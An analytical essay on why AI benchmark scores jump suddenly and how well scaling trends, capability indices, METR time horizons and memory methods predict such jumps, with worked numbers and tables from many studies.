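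| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

These models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date. The results still show that a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step can separate a model that completes 120 steps from one that completes more than 2,000. In real tasks, a model must also choose its steps, so a better score on this test wouldn't guarantee that it could complete longer tasks.

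### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula pⁿ assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Self-conditioning makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts, but differences in accuracy between tasks can make the overall success rate higher. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate per step on half of its 100-step tasks and 90% accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy is just under 95%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 0.6% of the tasks. It would actually complete about 45%, nearly all of them from the half where it is more accurate.

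Correcting errors can make an even bigger difference. If a model is 99% accurate per step and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. An AI agent that runs a program and sees an error message can often make such corrections. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, though often after much trial and error. They did worse at remembering small details when they got no sign that they had forgotten one.

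Weaker models recover from errors less reliably. *ReflectPO* (2026) found errors in 79% of Qwen3-8B's runs on one tool-use test and 96% on another, with only limited recovery. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews a finding that, without outside feedback, a model's attempts to correct its own reasoning don't reliably help and can make it worse.

Steps also differ in importance. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined long agent runs and found that the mistakes that started a failure were mostly in reasoning and planning. The running-total task leaves both out by design. A model that chooses the wrong plan at the beginning can fail even if it carries out every later step perfectly.

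### When the necessary items don't fit

A capacity threshold produces a jump even if every step is perfect. Suppose that a model reads K numbers once, each from −99 to 99, and must then recite them backwards. If its memory has room for only W of them, it has to guess the rest, and its chance of success is

(1/199)^(K−W) when W is less than K, and 1 otherwise.

For 20 numbers, the success rate is 0.0025% with room for 18, 0.5% with room for 19, and 100% with room for all 20. The earlier increases in memory were all necessary, but they barely changed the score.

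How much a model must hold at once depends on its method. To add the same 20 numbers one at a time, it needs only a running total and the next number. In an example from *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), a system must link a chain of facts but can bring only some of them into context. If even one is missing, the system can't guarantee the right answer. A larger context window would solve this, but so could fetching the facts in several rounds or compressing them without loss.

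Measured limits are usually less sharp. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of items with assigned values and increased the number of assignments until recall fell halfway to chance. In 12 models with up to 3 billion weights, the number of assignments at that point grew roughly as model size to the power 0.82, so a model ten times as large could handle about 6.6 times as many assignments. But a gradual loss of recall can cause a steep drop on a task that needs every item, such as adding up the rents of twenty offices.

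One experiment in *SCALECUA* (2026) varied only how much recent visual history an agent could use. The agent had to save several open web articles as PDFs and name each file after the article's title.

| Size of visual window | Successful runs out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 |

More memory made the task possible, but too much hindered the agent. With the smallest window, the agent saved the files but lost track of how to name them. With the two largest, it got stuck repeating actions, which the paper attributes to distraction by old images. This was only one task, and eight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, but the difference between zero and seven successes is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

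A model can also run out of capacity within a single pass. *Lost in Transmission* (2025) proposes that, even in very large models, only a small amount of information about earlier text can reach the point where the answer is produced. Chain of thought lets the model pass that information along in smaller pieces, though some problems would need an impractical number of steps.

### When the setup blocks an ability

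In other cases, the weights already contain the ability, but something in the setup hides it. If a model could solve 90% of problems, but an obstacle lets only 2% of those solutions through, its measured score is 1.8%. Removing the obstacle raises the score to 90% without any improvement in the model.

When two obstacles lower a model's score, removing the first can look unimportant. If the model would score 90% without them, and each independently lets through only 5% of its solutions, it scores 0.2% with both in place, 4.5% with one removed, and 90% with both removed. A forecaster who saw only the first removal might conclude that the setup hardly mattered.

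Retained reasoning and compaction on ARC-AGI-3 are one example of this. Sinha and colleagues provide a smaller one. With thinking turned off, none of the Qwen3 models they tested could reliably add the numbers assigned to two words in a single turn, but the same weights could with thinking turned on. Some failures occurred because the models wrote their working in the answer space, which counted as an error. The rest of the gain may come from the extra computation that thinking allows, so a single change can both remove an obstacle and add compute.

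### How to tell the causes apart

The three mechanisms can produce the same jump on a graph, but they predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time.

| Experiment | Compounding errors | Capacity threshold | Obstacle in the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give partial credit | Accuracy per step rises steadily before complete answers become common | The number of items recalled rises while complete answers stay rare | Depends on the obstacle; an answer in the wrong format may get no credit at all |
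| Enlarge the window and change nothing else | Little gain once everything fits | Success begins at about the size the task needs, and later for tasks with more items | Little gain unless the window was the obstacle |
| Allow many attempts under the old conditions | Occasional success, at a rate near pⁿ | No success beyond lucky guesses | Few or no successes, but many once the setting changes |

Changing the length of the task also helps distinguish compounding errors from a capacity limit. If errors compound at a constant rate, a model that completes 81% of 20-step tasks should complete about 66% of 40-step tasks and 43% of 80-step tasks. If its success rate stays near 100% up to 50 items and drops sharply at 60, a capacity limit is more likely. The five-house puzzles fit the second pattern, since deleting finished work made little difference until the ordinary chain of thought no longer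 fit in the context window.

The number of attempts needed to test whether compounding is the explanation depends on the accuracy per step. A model with 95% accuracy per step should complete a 100-step task about three times in 500 attempts, so failing all 500 would be evidence against compounding, but failing 50 out of 50 would not.

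## How well do scaling trends predict particular abilities?

Researchers can run experiments on a finished system to find out why its score jumped, but forecasters have to estimate the score before the system exists, usually by extending a trend. If they start from training compute, they predict the model's loss from the compute, its benchmark scores from the loss, and its performance in real work from the benchmark scores.

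### From compute to loss

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training tokens, because nobody can predict every next token. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

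Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. A later re-analysis of their data got somewhat different values. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Increasing both weights and tokens tenfold takes 100 times as much compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. The geometric average probability of the right token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

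This link holds better than the other two because training directly reduces the loss, and because the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so luck with individual words cancels out. The loss also changes continuously, whereas an answer to a test question usually counts as right or wrong. But the formula's constants apply only to one kind of training text and one model design. The formula also has no term for the context window, external memory, inference compute or the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, even though its weights, and therefore its loss, were the same.

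Leading companies have mostly kept their losses secret, so outsiders couldn't check this link on the newest models. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time, and proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two losses above correspond to perplexities of 6.9 and 6.1.

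### From loss to a benchmark score

Researchers usually predict benchmark scores by fitting one curve from compute to loss and then another from loss to the score, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. An error in the first curve carries over into the second.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. A few underlying factors account for most of the differences between these models across benchmarks. Within one model family, these factors rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, but families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues used such factors to predict some supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests.

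*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that a simple law can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute.

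The two results conflict less than they appear to. Prediction is much easier for a developer who keeps the data and training method fixed and changes only the scale than for someone comparing results from many experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, describes a finding that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size, design or way of splitting text into tokens changes. A forecaster outside the company rarely knows whether the data stayed the same.

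Memory may change the relationship between a model's loss and its abilities, even when the training data stays the same. Cheng and colleagues compared two models that predicted text equally well, and the one with a lookup table was better at following chains of variable assignments. A forecast based on loss would miss such a gain.

Forecasters can also drop the assumption that every task follows the same kind of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. But that average can hide a large error on a task where accuracy jumps suddenly, and the network has little information to work from when a model's earlier scores are all near zero.

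Scaling trends are also harder to apply to today's reasoning models, because much of their ability comes from training after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can shift scores substantially without changing pretraining compute. It therefore estimates the best score attainable with a given amount of compute, instead of the average score. This suits forecasting, where the question is usually whether any model will reach a threshold.

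### A steady index and sudden test scores

Because single benchmarks are hard to predict, many forecasters look at an index instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI assumes that each model has an ability θ, that each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness s, and that a model's score is about

1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d))).

It estimates all these values together, so it can compare models that never took the same test.

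Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. Another Epoch AI analysis finds that growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These rates agree fairly well, but the scores of individual models are less certain. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is five points wide, or about four months of progress.

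An index can rise steadily while scores on individual tests change very abruptly. Suppose the best model gains 15 points a year on the index, and two imaginary benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150. The first benchmark's questions vary widely in difficulty, while the second's all need about the same ability, so the second's curve is four times as steep.

| Month | Index | Score with varied questions | Score with similar questions |
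|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 145 | 30% | 3% |
| 8 | 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 155 | 70% | 97% |
| 16 | 160 | 84% | 99.9% |

The second benchmark goes from 3% to 97% in eight months even though the index does not accelerate. A real jump in one ability can also leave the index almost unchanged, because each benchmark is only a small part of it.

The index can also hide uneven progress. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, but that test has too little early data to rule one out.

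A single company can also speed up while the overall trend stays the same. METR, which measures time horizons, estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

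A forecaster who extended only the trend in training compute would have missed this change. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up and otherwise unchanged progress.

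### Time horizons

METR's measure has a more intuitive unit than an index. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks that includes 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. The horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but their doubling time depends on where the series starts. The last column shows what a 12-hour horizon would become after a year of growth at each rate. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

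| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, later in 2026 | about 4 months | 8 times | 96 hours |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours |

After one year, the forecasts range from about one working week to about five. The starting value is even less certain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top is almost four doublings above the bottom, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

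The estimates are so uncertain because the best models now solve most of METR's tasks. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated. If a model fails only a handful of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on those few results. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' horizons changed less.

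The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical workers, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This wouldn't affect the doubling time if the error multiplied all horizons equally, but it would if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data.

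Doublings of the time horizon also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the growth in those years required relatively little improvement in ability.

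In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Its new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities still improve exponentially, but models lag on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

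### From benchmarks to real work

METR lists ways its tasks differ from ordinary work: software scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these differences, together with a small and biased sample of human testers, make the graph nearly useless for predicting effects on the economy. The graph can still help compare models, since the same weaknesses affect all of them. But these weaknesses are a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job.

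*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects from employees. That standard is pass-or-fail, so the result doesn't show how close the models came.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks agents complete on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task matters about as much as its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code to run finished models.

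Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that AI models can complete real tasks of around 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

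The success rate explains much of the difference between a doubling in seven months and almost no growth. METR's curve, passed through OpenAI's two figures for each month, gives these rough values:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length completed half the time | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Length completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, while the 80% horizon barely changed, because the curve became flatter. The agents now fail at long tasks less often, but they still fail at short ones fairly often, probably for reasons that have little to do with length. These values are extrapolated to well below the two-hour minimum of the published figures, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. Even so, the example shows how two people can disagree about whether the same agents are improving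 quickly.

The same flattening would affect any forecast that converts an index into working time. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, in line with recent estimates. But the rule comes from METR's own benchmark, so it can't show that real work follows the same trend.

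### What could a forecaster have known in March?

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness was 0.50% in March 2026, 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September. In March there was only one score, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

Even a perfect forecast of the ECI would have helped little. To convert an ECI value into a benchmark score, a forecaster needs to know the benchmark's difficulty and steepness, and can't estimate either from scores near zero. Models can start at 0.50% both on a benchmark they will solve within six months and on one that will take them six years.

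The scoring rule squares a player's efficiency, so a model could complete levels and still score very little. The number of completed levels would have been a better early sign than the official score. ARC Prize also experimented with custom harnesses, and one took Opus 4.6 from complete failure to near-perfect play on a variant of one game. These experiments were evidence that the obstacle was partly in the setup, at least for some games.

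Results on the first version of the benchmark also gave reason to expect fast progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on it in 2024, and a version of o3 scored 75.7% before the end of that year. Given this precedent, a careful forecaster in March might have assigned a substantial probability to a score above 50% within a year, but no public information justified a confident forecast that it would take only six months.

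ARC Prize had good information about its own games but wrongly predicted how efficiently AI would play them. Before the launch, it tested about 500 members of the public and expected that AI would still need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median human player. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. This helps explain the steep rise in scores, because a model that understands a game both completes more levels and uses fewer actions, and the score counts both.

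By July, there were two scores from which to estimate a trend. A logistic curve multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor each month. The odds rose 86-fold from March to July, and another six weeks at that rate would have brought the score to about 66%, close to the actual 62.7%. A straight line would have given about 40%. But the close match may be luck, because a curve through two points fits them whether or not progress follows that curve, and the two scores came from different companies' models.

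### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave this a probability of 8.6%, and forecasters with strong records gave it 2.3%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

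Forecasts of AI's effect on AI research also look low. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team didn't expect a substantial one either. METR estimates that the speed-up at Anthropic is about twofold. Redactions make this estimate hard to check, and if it is too high, the forecasts may have been more accurate than they look.

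*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, shows how much the verdict depends on the measure. thezvi considers actual progress several months ahead of the scenario, on the basis of how much AI speeds up research. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that models can complete by more than 100 times. Both could be right, since an assistant that reliably handles only short tasks can still save researchers a lot of time. (At four months per doubling, a 100-fold error is a little over two years of progress.)

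Forecasts of benchmark performance have tended to be too cautious, but at least some forecasts of long, independent work have been much too bold. No single correction, such as always predicting an earlier date, would therefore suit every forecast.

### Converting other gains into training compute

Better memory or a better harness can raise a score without any retraining, and a trend in training compute doesn't include such gains. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, propose a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement without the new method. If S(C) is the score of an ordinary model trained with compute C, and S′(C) is the score with the method added, the gain is the number g for which

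S(gC) = S′(C).

If a benchmark score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a search tool adds 7 points to an existing model's score, the tool helps as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. This multiplier is the tool's compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues examined methods such as tools, prompting and selecting among several answers. Most of these methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would.

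Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a fivefold gain corresponds to nearly 11 months of ordinary software progress.

A method's compute-equivalent gain varies by task. Berges and colleagues' lookup table is one example, though it was part of the model during training. They found it was worth nearly a tenfold increase in training compute on trivia, but less on questions that require combining facts.

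The conversion doesn't work for some kinds of memory. If a task needs information that doesn't fit in the context window, more training compute may never make up for it, in which case no value of g satisfies the equation. The conversion also requires a measured curve S(C). ARC Prize's results give the effect of retained reasoning and compaction in points, but no one has published how the score changes with training compute alone, so those points can't yet be placed on a compute trend.

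### What a forecast has to state

A forecast about "AI models" and "a benchmark" does not specify most of the conditions that determine the score. The table gives an example of each condition for a question about ARC-AGI-3.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Any model on public sale by 31 March 2027 |
| Context window | At most a million tokens |
| What the system keeps | Its visible notes, but no private reasoning and no files |
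| Token budget | At most 500,000 output tokens per game |
| Harness | ARC Prize's Standard harness, in its September 2026 version |
| Success rate | At least half of the semi-private games completed in four out of five runs |

Companies often leave such conditions unequal in their own comparisons. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model at its extra-high setting with Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The reported difference was 5.5 percentage points, and the nine missing tasks alone could change it by a few points.

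Forecasts need to define the success rate carefully. On a test of questions about spreadsheets and reports, the same Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five of its attempts. If every question were equally hard for it, that would mean about 91% accuracy in a single attempt. Someone who needs dependable answers would want a different forecast from someone who can check several attempts.

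Average success rates also don't show how much extra attempts can help. A model that averages 10% might have a 10% chance of solving each question on every attempt, or it might always solve the same 10% of questions and never solve the rest. With ten attempts per question, the first model would solve about 65% of the questions at least once, while the second would still solve 10%.

Scores at several budgets therefore give a forecaster much more information than a single score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compares scores at different effort levels with the tokens and money used. It found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task. Forecasters can also use cost to compare models with people. Astra's run that scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted,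 before bonuses.

Curves are especially useful for judging memory, because its effect may appear only at large budgets. At 192,000 tokens in Wu and colleagues' experiments, continuing from summaries worked better than continuing from full previous attempts. A test at 16,000 tokens could not have shown this, because neither method had started by that point.

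## Would lasting memory across tasks bring a jump in capability?

Retained reasoning and summaries help a model within one task, but it normally starts the next task without them. A person who has spent a year in a job starts each day with what they have already learned. Researchers call learning that carries over in this way continual learning, and some forecasters think its absence is the main thing holding AI systems back.

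Suppose an assistant manages the leases of the company with twenty offices. It could store facts, such as the date the Leeds lease ends, and lessons, such as checking for amendments before adding up the rents. Both go into external memory and leave the model unchanged. Alternatively, training on its past work could change the model's weights, so that it reads leases better without looking anything up.

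### Storing facts about past work

Microsoft's *Memora*, presented in June 2026, stores facts from long conversations. It cuts a conversation into segments and turns them into entries, each with the full details and a label of six to eight words. In Microsoft's example, a user mentions that two colleagues have moved three deadlines. The entry contains all three dates, and its label records that Dave and Sarah agreed on a new timeline for Project Orion. Memora adds later news about the timeline to the same entry, so it doesn't end up with several versions.

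To answer a question, Memora searches the labels instead of the details. Each entry also has short tags, such as a person's name or the prototype schedule, that provide other ways to find it. The search can follow these tags to related entries, rephrase the query and try again. The answering model then reads only the entries the search found.

On LoCoMo, a test with conversations of about 600 turns, Memora answered 86.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.5% for a model that had the full conversation in context. On LongMemEval, which has longer conversations, it got 87.4%. It used up to 98% fewer tokens than reading the full conversation. *Memora* (2026) concludes that well-organised retrieval is more reliable than full context for reasoning over long histories.

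But software could also search the original conversation without making any notes. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this simpler method with six other memory systems. The same small Qwen3 model wrote all the answers in this table.

| What the model received | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, up to 100,000 tokens | 22.2 | 24.4 |
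| Notes from the best memory system | 64.0 | 53.9 |
| Passages from the best search of the original text | 78.0 | 56.2 |

The quality of the search mattered more than the notes. With a weaker search model, searching all the original messages scored 63.2 on LongMemEval-S, just below the best memory system. A better search model raised that score to 78.0. Zhou and colleagues then bypassed each system's search to test whether its notes contained the information needed. Some systems had lost it when they made the notes, while others had kept it but failed to find it. Zhou and colleagues did not test Memora, and its published scores come from a different setup, so it may do better than the six systems they tested.

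BEAM-100K is the part with the shortest conversations in BEAM, a benchmark that Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond a Million Tokens*. BEAM has 100 simulated conversations of up to 10 million tokens, and 2,000 questions about them. The questions cover ten abilities, including putting events in order, using the latest version of a fact, noticing contradictions and following an instruction from much earlier. Each question comes at the end of the conversation, and a language model usually scores the answer against a checklist.

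BEAM therefore measures whether a system can recover, combine and apply what someone said, not whether it gets better at its work from one task to the next. An assistant could answer every BEAM question correctly and still make the same mistake in every lease it reads. LoCoMo and LongMemEval have the same limitation, so high scores on these tests are weak evidence of continual learning.

### Storing lessons

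*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent gets better at a series of tasks if it keeps lessons from the earlier ones. After each task, a language model reads the record of the agent's attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The model then writes several short lessons, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. Before the next task, software finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. The collection of lessons starts empty, and the system only adds to it.

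The table compares the same models with and without the bank. WebArena has tasks on a few websites, including a shop and a forum. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software, and the Mind2Web figures are for unfamiliar domains.

| Test | Model | No memory | With lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
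| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Mind2Web, whole tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 1.7% |

On WebArena, lessons raised the smaller Gemini model's score above that of the larger one without memory. On the software tasks, lessons closed less than a quarter of the gap between the two models. The agents also needed fewer steps. Flash, for example, averaged 8.3 steps per WebArena task instead of 9.7.

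These gains don't come from repeating identical tasks, but many WebArena tasks use the same website, so a lesson about where a shop keeps its order history can help with any later question about orders. The evidence for new settings is much weaker. On the WebArena tasks that involve several websites, the percentages match a set of 29 tasks. The three models solved 3, 2 and 0 of these without memory and 4, 4 and 1 with it. In Mind2Web's unfamiliar domains, memory raised the share of individual steps Flash got right from 31.9% to 36.6%. But the success rate for whole tasks hardly changed, because a task counts as solved only if every step is right.

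Ho, Si and colleagues (2025), in *ArcMemo*, tried to store lessons general enough to apply to problems that look quite different. They used 100 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

Their system rewrites a worked solution as an outline of a program, then breaks it into reusable concepts with blanks to fill in. For example, the concept "sort objects" has a blank for what to sort them by. For a new puzzle, a reasoning model selects the concepts that might apply. OpenAI's o4-mini then writes a program using them, and software tests the program on the example pairs. If the program fails, o4-mini can try again.

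Ho and colleagues also tested simpler notes of the form "in this situation, try this". In one version, the system added new notes from o4-mini's own solutions during the test.

| Retries | No memory | Concepts, fixed | Simple notes, fixed | Simple notes, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 59.3% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 67.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 70.8% | 67.7% | 70.0% |

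The best-known result is the gain from 55.2% to 59.3%, but the concepts came from 160 human-written solutions, and the memory stayed fixed during the test. The result suggests that a model can apply abstract advice to unfamiliar puzzles, but not that it can learn such advice from its own work. Adding the model's own solutions helped only with two retries, and that 2.3-point gain was about as large as the variation between runs.

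The benefit of the concepts also shrank when o4-mini could retry. Ho and colleagues explain that a model with more inference compute can rediscover an idea instead of reading it in a note. If this is typical, lasting memory mainly saves compute. Ouyang and colleagues, however, found that memory helped more when the model had extra attempts. Taking the best of five attempts at the shopping tasks raised Flash's score by 3.2 points without memory and by 5.4 points with it. Their system also compares the five attempts when it writes new lessons, so extra attempts improve the memory.

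### Changing the weights

To put experience into a model's weights, a developer first turns records of past work into training examples. In one method, context distillation, a copy of the model produces answers with the records in its context, and the model is trained to give the same answers without them. The developer then has to check that the training hasn't damaged older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The new knowledge takes up no space in the context window and doesn't have to be retrieved, but it is much harder to inspect or delete than a note.

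Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, study a temporary version of this process. Their models have ordinary weights, which stay fixed after training, and also "fast weights", which change as the model reads. The fast weights in a layer form a matrix S. For each token, with key k and value v, the layer replaces S with

αS + βvkᵀ,

where α determines how much of the old content remains and β how strongly to add the new. Multiplying S by a query returns a blend of the stored values whose keys match it. Unlike the KV cache, S never grows, so it has to compress what the model has read.

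When the context window fills, the model stops reading and enters what Lee and colleagues call sleep. It runs the same text through its layers several times and refines the fast weights on each pass. The software then deletes the KV cache. Later, the model has to answer from its fast weights in a single pass, without a chain of thought.

One experiment separated how much a model must store from how much it must compute. A small model read four binary strings of 24 digits, each removed from context before the next arrived. It then had to give what the first digit of each string would be after 32 steps of a cellular automaton. With one pass over each string, it got all four answers right about 10% of the time, close to guessing. Two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four to more than 30%. Easier versions of the task used strings at least as long, so the model needed more computation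 rather than more storage.

Lee and colleagues also trained two existing language models, Ouro and Jet-Nemotron, on arithmetic word problems that were too long for their windows. The table gives accuracy with one pass and with the longest sleep, which was four passes for Ouro and six for Jet-Nemotron.

| Model | Operations in the problem | One pass | Longest sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights | 6 | 41.9% | 61.5% |
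| | 8 | 21.0% | 27.2% |
| Jet-Nemotron, 2 billion weights | 6 | 74.2% | 81.2% |
| | 8 | 35.1% | 38.8% |

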